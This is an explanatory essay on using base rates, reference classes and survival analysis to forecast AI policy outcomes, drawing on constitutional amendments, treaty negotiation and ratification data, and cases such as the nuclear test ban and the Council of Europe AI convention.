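# Base rates for treaties, laws, voluntary commitments and moratoria in forecasting AI policy

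## What is a base rate for a policy outcome?

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use base rates to make a first numerical estimate for an uncertain event, such as a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) or the passage of a bill, before they consider its particular details.

Amendments to the US Constitution are a good first example because the record is public and goes back to 1789. Since then, Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states, which have ratified 27. The base rate of success for an amendment that has reached the states is therefore 27 out of 33, or 82%. But members of Congress had introduced about 11,985 amendments by January 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution*, so the success rate measured from introduction is roughly 0.2%. A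 forecaster who uses one rate where the other applies will be off by a factor of more than 300.

The forecaster Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people often use "base rate" interchangeably with "outside view", "reference class" and "prior probability". Taking the outside view means starting from past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand, which is the inside view. A prior probability is a forecaster's estimate before weighing new evidence, and a base rate is one possible source for it.

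*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two views with a question from a 2019 tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile that summer. One reasoned about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another observed that the last known such launch was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier to detect reference classes in forecasters' written reasoning, applied it across several tournaments, and found that the most accurate forecasters used reference classes more. This is a correlation, and good forecasters differ from poor ones in other ways too. The researchers also accept that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude class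 of dissimilar cases.

### Four choices behind every count

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster has to decide which cases to include, when to start timing each one, which event ends the timing, and how to treat cases that never reach that event.

The list of cases can be imprecise. The Senate describes the figure of 11,985 amendments as an approximation because early Congresses indexed proposals poorly and members often introduce identical resolutions on popular subjects. Limits on the number of cosponsors may add to the duplication. If each copy counts as a case, the success rate per idea is higher than 0.2%. The rate also depends on the period. The National Constitution Center's *Newly proposed constitutional amendments face steep challenges* counts more than 1,400 proposals since 1992, none of which Congress sent to the states. At the long-run rate of 33 in 11,985, Congress would have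 sent about four.

A reference class can also have the conclusion built into it. The forecasting course text *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) gives the example of an article that put Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 presidential election at 3%. The article placed Trump in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", and no such candidate had ever won. The course text recommends using the simplest class available or averaging over several. One forecast of an AI treaty uses a weighted average of five classes.

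A duration runs from a starting date, which for an amendment could be the day a member introduced the text or the day Congress sent it to the states. A case already under way should be compared only with past cases that got at least as far. The course text uses an example from November 2021, whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who left office sooner than that raises the figure to 49 of 53, or 92%. Likewise, a bill that has cleared its committee should be compared with other bills that cleared committee.

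The measured time to complete a treaty depends on whether it counts as finished when diplomats agree on the text, when ministers sign it, or when it becomes binding. These dates can be years apart.

Four of the 33 amendments are still pending, the oldest since 1789, because they have no deadline. These cases are censored, meaning that their outcome had not occurred when the data ended, so the data give only a minimum duration for each. Two more amendments, on equal rights for women and on representation for the District of Columbia, missed their deadlines. Leaving out all six when measuring how long ratification takes would make it seem that ratification always happens, and usually quickly.

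### Typical durations and survival curves

The amendments also show how much a "typical" duration depends on these choices. The table gives the time from Congress's approval to ratification.

| Cases counted | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| The 27 ratified amendments | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, without the 27th Amendment | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The 27, with the Bill of Rights as one case | 12.6 | 1.0 |
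| All 33, including the six that the states did not ratify | cannot be calculated | 2.2 |

The mean is the total time divided by the number of cases, and the median is the time by which half the cases had finished. The 27th Amendment, on congressional pay, took nearly 203 years to ratify, while the other 26 each took less than four. That one case raises the mean to 9.1 years, more than twice as long as any of the others took, but barely affects the median. The median does depend on how cases are counted. Congress sent out the ten amendments in the Bill of Rights together and they became law on the same day, so they could be counted as one decision instead of ten, which cuts the median by half.

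The last row has a median because more than half of the 33 have finished. It has no mean because four are still running, and nobody knows when or whether they will end.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study closes, and they handle it with survival analysis. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that such durations usually include many early events and a few very late ones, so researchers seldom report the mean. Two ideas from survival analysis recur in policy research.

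A survival curve is a graph or table of the share of cases still running after each length of time. Of the 33 amendments, 73% still lacked ratification after one year, 61% after two, 27% after three and 21% after four. The share barely falls over the next two centuries. The median is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. The states ratified nine of the 33 amendments within a year, a hazard of 27%. In the second year they ratified four of the remaining 24, or 17%. The hazard rose to 55% in the third year, mostly because of the Bill of Rights, and fell to 22% in the fourth. Only one of the seven amendments left after that has been ratified.

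The two measures are linked because a statistician draws the curve by multiplying together the shares of cases that survived each successive interval. A censored case counts among the cases at risk while it is observed, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a success or a failure. Clark and colleagues say the method is valid only if the cases that drop out had the same prospects as those that stayed in. Policy data often break this condition. Only 16 of the required 38 states had ratified the District of Columbia amendment when it expired in 1985, so treating it as censored would overstate its chances.

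### From a yearly chance to a chance by a date

Forecasting questions usually have a deadline, so a hazard rate needs converting. Suppose an event has a steady 5% chance of happening in any year in which it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one year without it is 95%, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that it happens within ten years is what remains:

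1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

If an event has a yearly hazard h, the chance that it occurs within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. At 5% a year, that is about 40% over ten years. Adding the yearly chances would give 50%, which is too high because it counts later years' chances even when the event has already occurred. The mean and median waits also differ. At a steady 5% a year, the mean wait is 20 years, but half of all cases finish within about 13.5 years.

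This calculation depends heavily on the rate being steady. Suppose an event has a 1% chance in each of the first five years and a 9% chance in each of the next five. The average is still 5% a year, and the ten-year chance is 41%, almost the same as with a steady rate. But the five-year chance is about 5%, while a steady rate implies 23%. If the 9% years come first, the five-year chance is 38%. So an average rate can give roughly the right answer for a distant deadline but a badly wrong one for a near deadline.

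Extrapolating from the early years is even riskier. A forecaster who saw only the 1% years would put the ten-year chance at 10%, not 41%. For the amendments, the same method gives an overestimate. Holding their first-year hazard of 27% steady implies that 96% would succeed within ten years, but only 79% did. This is partly because popular amendments pass quickly and leave the contested ones behind, so the hazard for the group falls even if no single amendment's prospects have changed. A forecaster can replace the constant rate by multiplying together a different survival chance for each year, but those chances are hard to estimate.

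The fact that an outcome has never happened does not justify a forecast of 0%. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* offers a rule of thumb, derived from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that after n opportunities without an occurrence, the next one has a 1/(n + 2) chance. By this rule, someone who was late to the first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third. The rule works poorly when there is little history. With no past opportunities, it gives 50%, which is far too high for most political events. Forecasters also have to decide what counts as an opportunity, and for something like an international halt to AI development, it is not obvious whether to count years, summits or formal proposals.

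### The stages of a treaty

A treaty starts as a proposal, and governments may take years to decide whether to open talks on it. If the talks succeed, negotiators adopt a final text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, states then normally sign the treaty to formally approve the text. Signing usually does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations, but the state must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

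A state consents to be bound by a treaty it has signed when it ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document with the treaty's official custodian. A vote in the national parliament is not enough by itself. States generally have no deadline for ratifying, so a signed treaty can remain a censored case indefinitely. A state that never signed can often join in one step, called accession.

A treaty enters into force on the date it becomes binding, and its text normally sets the condition for this. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states to join. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications and then a wait of at least 60 days. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by every state on a specified list, so any one of them can delay its entry into force. Once a treaty is in force, governments implement it by passing the necessary laws and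 setting up any monitoring it requires.

For example, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024 (Eunews, 2024). By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. A 2023 forecast that an international AI treaty would exist by 2026 was therefore correct if it meant a signed text, but not if it meant a binding treaty.

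### The stages of a bill

Bills in the US Congress go through a series of steps that must be finished by a fixed date. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the usual sequence. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. If a majority of the committee approves a bill, the full chamber can debate and vote on it. In the Senate, ending debate over determined opposition usually takes three-fifths of the members. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Many bills skip some of these steps or take them in a different order.

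A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. Once a Congress has ended, the fate of every bill is known, so the share that became law needs no correction for bills still pending. But each reintroduction counts as a new bill, so an idea that members bring back in five successive Congresses shows up as four failures and perhaps one success.

The last stage is application, when people have to obey the law. The EU's AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and came into force that August, but its rules on AI models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). So a question about when the EU "regulated AI" has at least three defensible answers, spread over more than two years.

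### What people forecast about AI

Most forecasts of AI policy concern one of four outcomes: an international treaty, a pause in AI development, a national law, or companies keeping their promises. Each forecast has to name the stage it is about, which is harder for some outcomes than for others. Treaties and laws leave dated official records, so a forecast about them only has to name a stage, such as entry into force or a president's signature, and the states or legislature concerned.

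A pause is harder to define. Governments could announce one without enforcing it, or companies could stop training new models without announcing anything, and the chance that a pause begins is a separate quantity from how long it lasts. Company promises are the hardest of the four to count. No official body records when a company keeps a promise, many promises have no deadline, and the wording is often so vague that two careful readers could disagree about whether the company has complied. A base rate for kept promises therefore depends on who judged them, as well as on the four choices that affect any other count.

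## How long does it take to negotiate an international agreement?

Governments that reached an international agreement usually took two or three years to negotiate it, though some finished within a month and others needed more than a decade. Most of the measurements cover trade deals, which are numerous and publicly announced. Nearly all the measurements leave out talks that failed.

### Multilateral agreements

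The broadest dataset covers multilateral agreements on many subjects. Gilligan and Simonelli introduced it in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) because hardly anyone had collected such data before. For each of 170 agreements, they recorded how long negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, timed 168 agreements from the first written proposal to signature, so her measure includes any time the proposer spent persuading other governments to begin talks. Guest (2023), who used the data to forecast an AI treaty in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, reports a mean of 2.9 years for agreements since 1945. For security agreements that a great power proposed, the mean is 3.2 years.

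Simonelli tested whether the length of talks depended on the number of parties, the planned duration of the agreement, and the involvement of intergovernmental and nongovernmental organisations. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. A proposal from a body like the United Nations is therefore not a reliable sign that a treaty will be quick.

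### Trade agreements

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal. The average gap was 28 months. Governments often signed weeks or months after announcing the deal, because lawyers still had to turn it into a contract.

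To find out what lengthened talks, they used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool of survival analysis:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard rate, the rate at which talks still running at time t conclude. The baseline h₀(t) shows how that rate changes as talks go on, and it can take any shape. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as the number of countries, and each β is that feature's weight, estimated from the data. The model is "proportional" because a feature changes the hazard by the same percentage however long the talks have lasted.

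Moser and Rose found four features that mattered. Their coefficients translate into these effects, each with the other features held constant:

| Feature of the talks | Coefficient | Change in the hazard of concluding |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many partners | −0.642 | 36% lower |
| Partners from more than one region | −0.687 | 50% lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to GDP | 0.585 | 50% higher |
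| Twice the income per person | 0.245 | 19% higher |

The effects multiply, so eight countries from different regions would have about a fifth of the hazard of two countries in the same region with similar incomes and openness to trade. Their talks would take exactly five times as long only if the hazard were constant over time. Population, differences in income between the partners, and the participation of the United States or the EU had no clear effect.

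Moser and Rose also list the rounds of worldwide trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, had 123 participants and took 91 months. Moser and Rose conclude that such large negotiations have poor prospects. However, the number of participants and the length of the talks are less closely related than they suggest. The Torquay Round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next round had 26 and took 16 months. The later rounds also dealt with much more than tariffs, and eight rounds are too few to separate the effect of more countries from that of more subjects.

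Studies of regional trade deals suggest that subject matter itself affects how long negotiations take. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, examined 198 sets of trade talks after 1990 and compared each new agreement with its members' earlier ones across 152 possible provisions. Democracies generally finished faster than autocracies, but this advantage disappeared once a deal required new commitments on about 19% of the provisions. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards were the hardest subjects. Mölders (2015), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, found that agreements with more provisions beyond ordinary tariff cuts took longer to negotiate and to ratify.

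Durations also vary widely in Lechner and Wüthrich's data. The mean was 912 days, or two and a half years, well above the median of about 645 days because, as with the constitutional amendments, a few very slow cases pull it up. The standard deviation, a measure of how far cases typically lie from the mean, was 805 days. India and Sri Lanka signed after 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took 5,072.

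Two other datasets cover narrower groups. The Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that 20 US bilateral trade deals took a year and a half on average to agree, as reported by the World Economic Forum (2016). In *Cheap talk*, Baccini (2014) studied 84 bilateral negotiations between developed and developing countries from 1990 to 2007 and found that they took between one and nine years, with a mean of three.

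| Dataset | Cases | Timed from | Timed to | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonelli | 168 multilateral agreements | First written proposal | Signature | 2.9 |
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade agreements | Announcement of talks | Announcement of a deal | 2.3 |
| Lechner and Wüthrich | 198 trade agreements | Start of talks | Signature | 2.5 |
| Baccini | 84 trade negotiations, 70 of them successful | Start of talks | Signature, if any | 3.0 |
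| Peterson Institute | 20 US trade deals | Start of talks | Agreement | 1.5 |

The means are close together, but they measure slightly different things. Simonelli starts counting earlier than the others do, so her agreements may have spent less time in formal talks than the trade deals did. The trade figures also cover a kind of agreement that governments have made hundreds of times, with experienced negotiators and model texts that they would lack on a new subject.

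### Agreements with an expiry date

Negotiators can influence how long their talks last through the design of the agreement. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Bargaining lasted twice as long for agreements with no fixed term as for those that would expire after a set period.

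Their explanation is that a government has more reason to hold out for better terms if it will have to live with them indefinitely. With a five-year agreement, it can accept a disappointing clause and try to change it at renewal. The drawback is that the agreement may lapse.

Governments may include expiry dates more often on subjects where agreement was already easier, so the comparison does not prove that adding one would halve the length of any given negotiation. Still, a forecaster who knows that negotiators are discussing a temporary arrangement has some reason to expect a quicker result than the overall average.

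### How the starting date changes the answer

The longest negotiation in Lechner and Wüthrich's data, between Australia and South Korea, is listed at 5,072 days, or nearly 14 years, but that length depends heavily on the start date. The two governments signed in April 2014, so the count starts in 2000. They did not formally open negotiations until 2009, and counting from then gives about five years. Correcting this case would lower the mean for all 198 agreements by only about two weeks, but it would remove the most extreme example of delay.

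Official trade rounds have the same problem. Moser and Rose's paper lists the Kennedy Round as lasting 37 months, starting in May 1964. Their column on the same research reproduces two other economists' figures, which start the round in 1963 and make it 42 months long. For the preceding Dillon Round, the two lists give 22 months and 10 months.

So if governments have only begun to talk about having talks, an average that runs from the formal opening will be too short.

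### A framework first and a protocol later

Governments sometimes split a difficult negotiation in two. They first sign a framework convention, which sets out general aims and procedures, and later add a protocol with specific obligations. The best-known example is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer.

A United Nations working group began negotiating on ozone in January 1982. In March 1985 its work led to the Vienna Convention, under which states promised to cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention did not require them to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, because governments could not agree on how to do so. They arranged to keep working towards a protocol.

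Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol opened in December 1986, after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the protocol nine months later, in September 1987. It required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Governments later strengthened this to a complete phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate counting from the opening of its own talks, two and a half years from the Vienna Convention, and five years and eight months from the first meeting of the working group. The shortest figure is the right one for forecasting how quickly states can add obligations to an existing framework, while the longest is the better guide when negotiations start without one.

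If many agreements in a dataset are additions to earlier ones, the average negotiating time will understate how long governments take to regulate a subject for the first time. For example, a dataset that counted the ozone treaties separately would record one negotiation of 38 months and another of nine, with a mean of about two years, but governments took almost six years to get from the first meeting to binding limits on CFCs.

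A strong protocol may not follow soon after a framework. Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, in December 1997. That gap was more than twice as long as the one between the ozone treaties.

### Talks that stalled or failed

Simonelli's data and Moser and Rose's include only agreements that governments concluded. Hamanaka (2018), in *Why Breakup?*, points out a related weakness in research on why countries form trade agreements, which had counted both talks that broke down and talks that never began as the absence of an agreement.

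Failed negotiations can last as long as successful ones. In 1995 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. They missed their 1997 deadline and extended the talks. France withdrew in October 1998, and the negotiations ended that December after more than three years, longer than the average successful negotiation in most of the datasets above.

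Many talks have no such clear ending. WTO members launched the Doha Round in November 2001 and have never concluded it. It had lasted more than 123 months when Moser and Rose wrote their paper. Members did complete a separate agreement on customs procedures in 2013, but by 2015 they no longer agreed on whether the round's original mandate still applied. In a survival analysis, Doha could count as a censored case of about 25 years or as a failure with a disputed date.

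Talks between the United States and the EU on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership are similarly hard to classify. After three years of negotiation, ministers pronounced them dead or, in the words of The Nation's *Another Free-Trade Deal Bites the Dust*, "at least temporarily moribund".

A proposed ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons barely reached the negotiating stage. The United Nations General Assembly called for such a treaty in December 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate it. The conference decides by consensus, so a single member can block progress, and it has never held sustained negotiations on the text. If timed from the first proposal, as in Simonelli's data, the treaty would be a censored case of more than 30 years. A dataset that starts with substantive talks might not include it at all.

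Negotiations can run well past an official deadline, as those on plastic pollution have. In March 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly asked governments to complete a binding treaty by the end of 2024. The session meant to finish the work, in Busan, South Korea, ended without an agreed text in December 2024, and so did another in Geneva in August 2025. One of the main disputes was whether to limit plastic production, which several oil-producing states opposed. By the end of the Geneva session, 41 months had passed since the mandate, longer than the mean in any of the five datasets.

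### What share of negotiations succeed?

Guest looked hard for data on what share of proposed international agreements governments go on to conclude, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset on this. Proposals are difficult to count because any government or campaign group can make one, and many are barely documented.

Konken (2021) listed every negotiation for a preferential trade agreement, which gives its members better access to one another's markets, that the United States or Canada started between 1980 and 2020. The two countries ratified 35 agreements, while another 31 attempts produced no treaty, a failure rate of just under half. An earlier paper, *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020), found that half of these countries' trade negotiations failed, compared with a third of their negotiations on bilateral investment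 treaties.

The success rate is higher in Baccini's data, where 70 of 84 negotiations (83%) had led to a signed agreement by 2007. Some of the other 14 may still have been under way. But his records may be missing talks that governments quietly abandoned. He limited the study to developed countries' bilateral deals with developing ones partly because information on other negotiations was so incomplete. For agreements signed after 2000, about 40% of the dates were missing, mostly for small, poor countries.

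These counts suggest that between half and five-sixths of trade negotiations succeed once governments open them. The success rate counted from first proposal must be lower, since some proposals never lead to talks, but nobody knows by how much. The difference could be large, as it is for constitutional amendments. The trade rates also may not apply to arms control or technology, where a government may worry more about cheating and have less to gain from a modest deal.

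### How the missing cases bias a forecast

Leaving out failed talks makes agreement look more likely than it is. In Lechner and Wüthrich's data, half of the agreements were complete within about 21 months. Newly opened talks would have a 50% chance of success within that time only if all talks eventually succeeded. If 53% succeed, as in Konken's count, the chance is 0.53 × 0.50, or about 27%. With Baccini's 83%, it is about 42%. If governments have not yet opened talks, the forecaster must also multiply by the chance that they will, and allow for the time before talks begin.

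The error grows the longer talks last. A survival curve built only from successes must eventually fall to zero, so it makes negotiations in their fifth year seem almost certain to finish soon. But the longer talks have been running, the larger the share that will never finish. All 88 of the negotiations Moser and Rose studied reached a deal, so their results can only show that bilateral deals were quicker than multilateral ones, not that they were "much more likely to be concluded", as the paper says.

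Durations are also biased. A dataset that ends in 2009 can include talks that began in 2006 only if they finished within three years, so the average is too short, especially when many negotiations began near the end of the period. Researchers can reduce the problem by including unfinished talks as censored cases, as Baccini did. He found that when both sides had low corruption and strong legal systems, talks never lasted more than four years. Otherwise, more than 30% of talks were still unfinished after four years.

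These biases matter less when forecasting when governments will sign an agreement, assuming that they eventually do. Past successes are then the right reference class, and forecasters need to correct only for the slow cases missing from it. The opposite mistake is to use a reference class of famous deadlocks such as Doha, which would make almost any agreement seem out of reach. These deadlocks are well known partly because they have lasted so long.

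## How long does a signed treaty take to enter into force?

Most treaties that take effect do so within about five years of signing, but some take decades and others never take effect. The wait depends on the entry-into-force threshold (the condition set in the treaty's text) and on how quickly the governments that count towards it ratify.

### How thresholds work

A treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. Any state counts toward that number, so no single government can hold up the treaty. Negotiators can also name particular states that must ratify, which gives each named state a veto. Or they can require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of some total, such as greenhouse gas emissions, so that only states with a large share have much power to block the treaty.

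To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%, so after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

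The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change had a similar rule, requiring 55 parties with 55% of global emissions, but took effect in less than 11 months. China and the United States, with 38% of emissions between them, joined on the same day in September 2016.

In an undergraduate research paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) argues that states demand more than a minimum number of ratifications when they fear free riders, meaning countries that benefit from others' restraint without exercising any themselves. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties in the sample of 74 multilateral treaties required ratification by particular states or groups of states. A government that promises to treat its own citizens well loses little if others do not, whereas one that cuts emissions may lose business to countries that keep polluting. A treaty limiting AI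 development would raise a similar worry about competition, so its negotiators might well insist that certain states join before it binds anyone.

### Measured delays

Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on intellectual property policy, listed the dates of 50 agreements and the dates they came into force. The 29 intellectual property treaties took a mean of 4.13 years to come into force and a median of 3.56. The other 21 agreements, on subjects from outer space to tobacco, took a mean of 3.42 years and a median of 1.86.

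These averages omit seven agreements, four of them because they were not yet in force. A few dates are also wrong. The list gives 2009 instead of 1999 as the year the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines took effect, and it dates the Patent Cooperation Treaty from a 2001 amendment instead of its signing in 1970. Two of the four pending agreements have since taken effect, one after nearly eight years and the other after ten. With these corrections and all 50 agreements counted, the median is about 4.2 years for intellectual property treaties and 1.9 years for the rest. The mean for intellectual property treaties can no longer be calculated, because two of them, from 1989 and 2011, are still not in force.

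The intellectual property treaties took longer even though they needed fewer ratifications, eight on average against 22 for the others. Individual agreements on the list show how little the number alone reveals:

| Agreement | Ratifications required | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) | 20 | 0.8 |
| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) | 40 | 1.8 |
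| Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) | 50 | 1.9 |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) | 30 | 5.2 |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | 35 | 9.1 |
| Vienna Agreement on classifying images in trademarks (1973) | 5 | 12.2 |

Negotiators probably set high thresholds where they expect wide support, which would explain why treaties that need 40 or 50 ratifications can enter into force quickly. Few governments hurry to ratify a treaty on classifying trademarks, so even five ratifications can take 12 years.

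Domestic politics also slows ratification. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992), a study of 61 environmental treaties that European countries entered into between 1972 and 1992, points to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty and to the economic sacrifices that such treaties often demand. The people who have to carry out a treaty may also have had no part in negotiating it. US states and Canadian provinces, for example, have to implement any acid rain agreement between their national governments.

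### The chance that a given country ratifies

Another way to estimate the delay is to start from the hazard rate for a single country. Across 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, the chance that a given country ratified a given treaty was 1.8% in the opening year and 2.3% in each of the next two. The share of countries that had ratified after three years was therefore:

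1 − (0.982 × 0.977 × 0.977) ≈ 0.063, or about 6%.

The yearly chance then declined to about 1% from the fifth year and to almost nothing after the sixteenth.

The 6% ratification rate is low partly because it counts nearly every country in the world as eligible for every treaty. The average treaty had 12 ratifications after three years, which is 6% of about 190 countries. All 255 treaties were legally open to every country, but more than half had a regional focus, such as protecting the north-east Atlantic coast, so many of the countries that did not ratify had no reason to.

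The number of ratifications is therefore a better guide than the percentage. On average, a treaty had three ratifications after one year, eight after two, 12 after three and 17 after five. At that pace, a treaty needing five would reach its threshold in the second year, while one needing 20 would take more than five years. The typical treaty was probably slower, because a few very popular ones raise the average.

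How long a treaty takes also depends heavily on which countries have to ratify it. By 2000 France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the 255 treaties and the United Kingdom 126, but Russia had ratified only 82, the United States 74, China 50 and India 49. European regional treaties account for some of the gap. Even so, a threshold that names the United States, China and India is much harder to meet than one that any group of states can satisfy.

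Ratifications also tend to cluster by region. The odds that a country would ratify were about a third higher when the share of countries in its region that had already ratified was ten percentage points higher. Forecasters should therefore not treat neighbours' decisions as independent, although this pattern does not prove that neighbours influence one another, because they often have similar interests.

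### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside any country's control, took effect unusually quickly once it opened for signature, but the earlier stages were slow. The United Nations General Assembly set up a working group in 2004, formal negotiations began in 2018, and governments adopted the text in June 2023. The treaty opened for signature that September and needed 60 ratifications to take effect.

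Fewer than 15 states ratified in the first year, and at that pace the treaty would have taken at least four years to reach its threshold of 60. But many governments aimed to ratify in time for a United Nations ocean conference in Nice in June 2025, and nearly 20 ratified around that date. The 60th ratification came on 19 September 2025, and the treaty entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, 28 months after it had opened for signature.

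Sixty states, about 31% of the world's countries, had ratified within two years. The environmental hazard rates imply only 4% in that time. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, an older treaty on the same subject, fits those rates better. It also needed 60 ratifications, but it opened for signature in December 1982 and did not take effect until November 1994, largely because industrialised countries objected to its rules on mining the deep seabed.

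The High Seas Treaty now binds the states that have ratified it. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified. This did not delay the treaty's entry into force for other states, because the treaty required only a set number of ratifications, whichever states they came from.

### The nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force 30 years later. It can take effect only after all 44 states listed in the treaty have ratified it. Negotiators chose states that had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, so that the treaty would cover every country then thought able to build a nuclear weapon.

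India opposed the treaty during the negotiations and objected to being on the list. It used the consensus rule of the Conference on Disarmament to block the text, so supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The treaty still cannot enter into force unless India ratifies it.

By 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 on the list. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the number of required states that have ratified can also fall.

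The test ban would have been in force by 2001 if it had needed only 60 ratifications, as the High Seas Treaty did, but it would not have bound the United States, China, India or Pakistan. A demanding threshold protects states from being bound while their rivals remain free, but it also means the treaty may never bind anyone. The test ban has had some effect even though it is not in force. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and most nuclear powers have voluntarily halted testing.

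Applying the average ratification rate to this treaty would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Its entry into force depends on whether the most reluctant state on the list ratifies, and even many ratifications by other countries are weak evidence that it will.

### US Senate consent

The United States is one of the states holding up the test ban. Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can block ratification when all 100 attend. In October 1999, 48 senators voted for the test ban and 51 against.

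Outright rejections like this are rare. More often, the president never sends a signed treaty to the Senate, or the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee does not act on it. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire at the end of a Congress. A labour convention that President Truman submitted in 1949 is still pending. Truman also submitted the convention against genocide that year, and the Senate consented in 1986. Counting only the treaties approved within two years, the lifetime of a bill, would therefore understate how many the Senate eventually approves.

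Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law as a treaty does. Congress can authorise or approve one by ordinary legislation, as it usually does for trade deals, or the president can rely on existing powers. More than nine in ten US international agreements since the Second World War have been executive agreements.

President Obama used this route to join the Paris Agreement, which helped it reach its threshold quickly. Negotiators had made this easier by leaving countries' emission targets legally non-binding, so he could argue that the agreement required no new US law. A president acting alone cannot promise anything beyond the powers of the office, such as limits on companies that existing statutes do not authorise. An agreement joined this way may also be less durable, because a later president can leave it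 just as easily.

The legal form of an AI treaty therefore matters as much as the politics in forecasting whether the US will join. A general pledge to share information could take effect with the president's approval alone. Binding limits on private developers would probably need legislation or a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention has a low threshold for entry into force but was still well short of it in late 2026. Work began in September 2019 with a preparatory committee, which published possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. A successor committee drafted the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that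 this committee was discussing a first draft by September 2022 and had a deadline of November 2023, so it finished about four months late.

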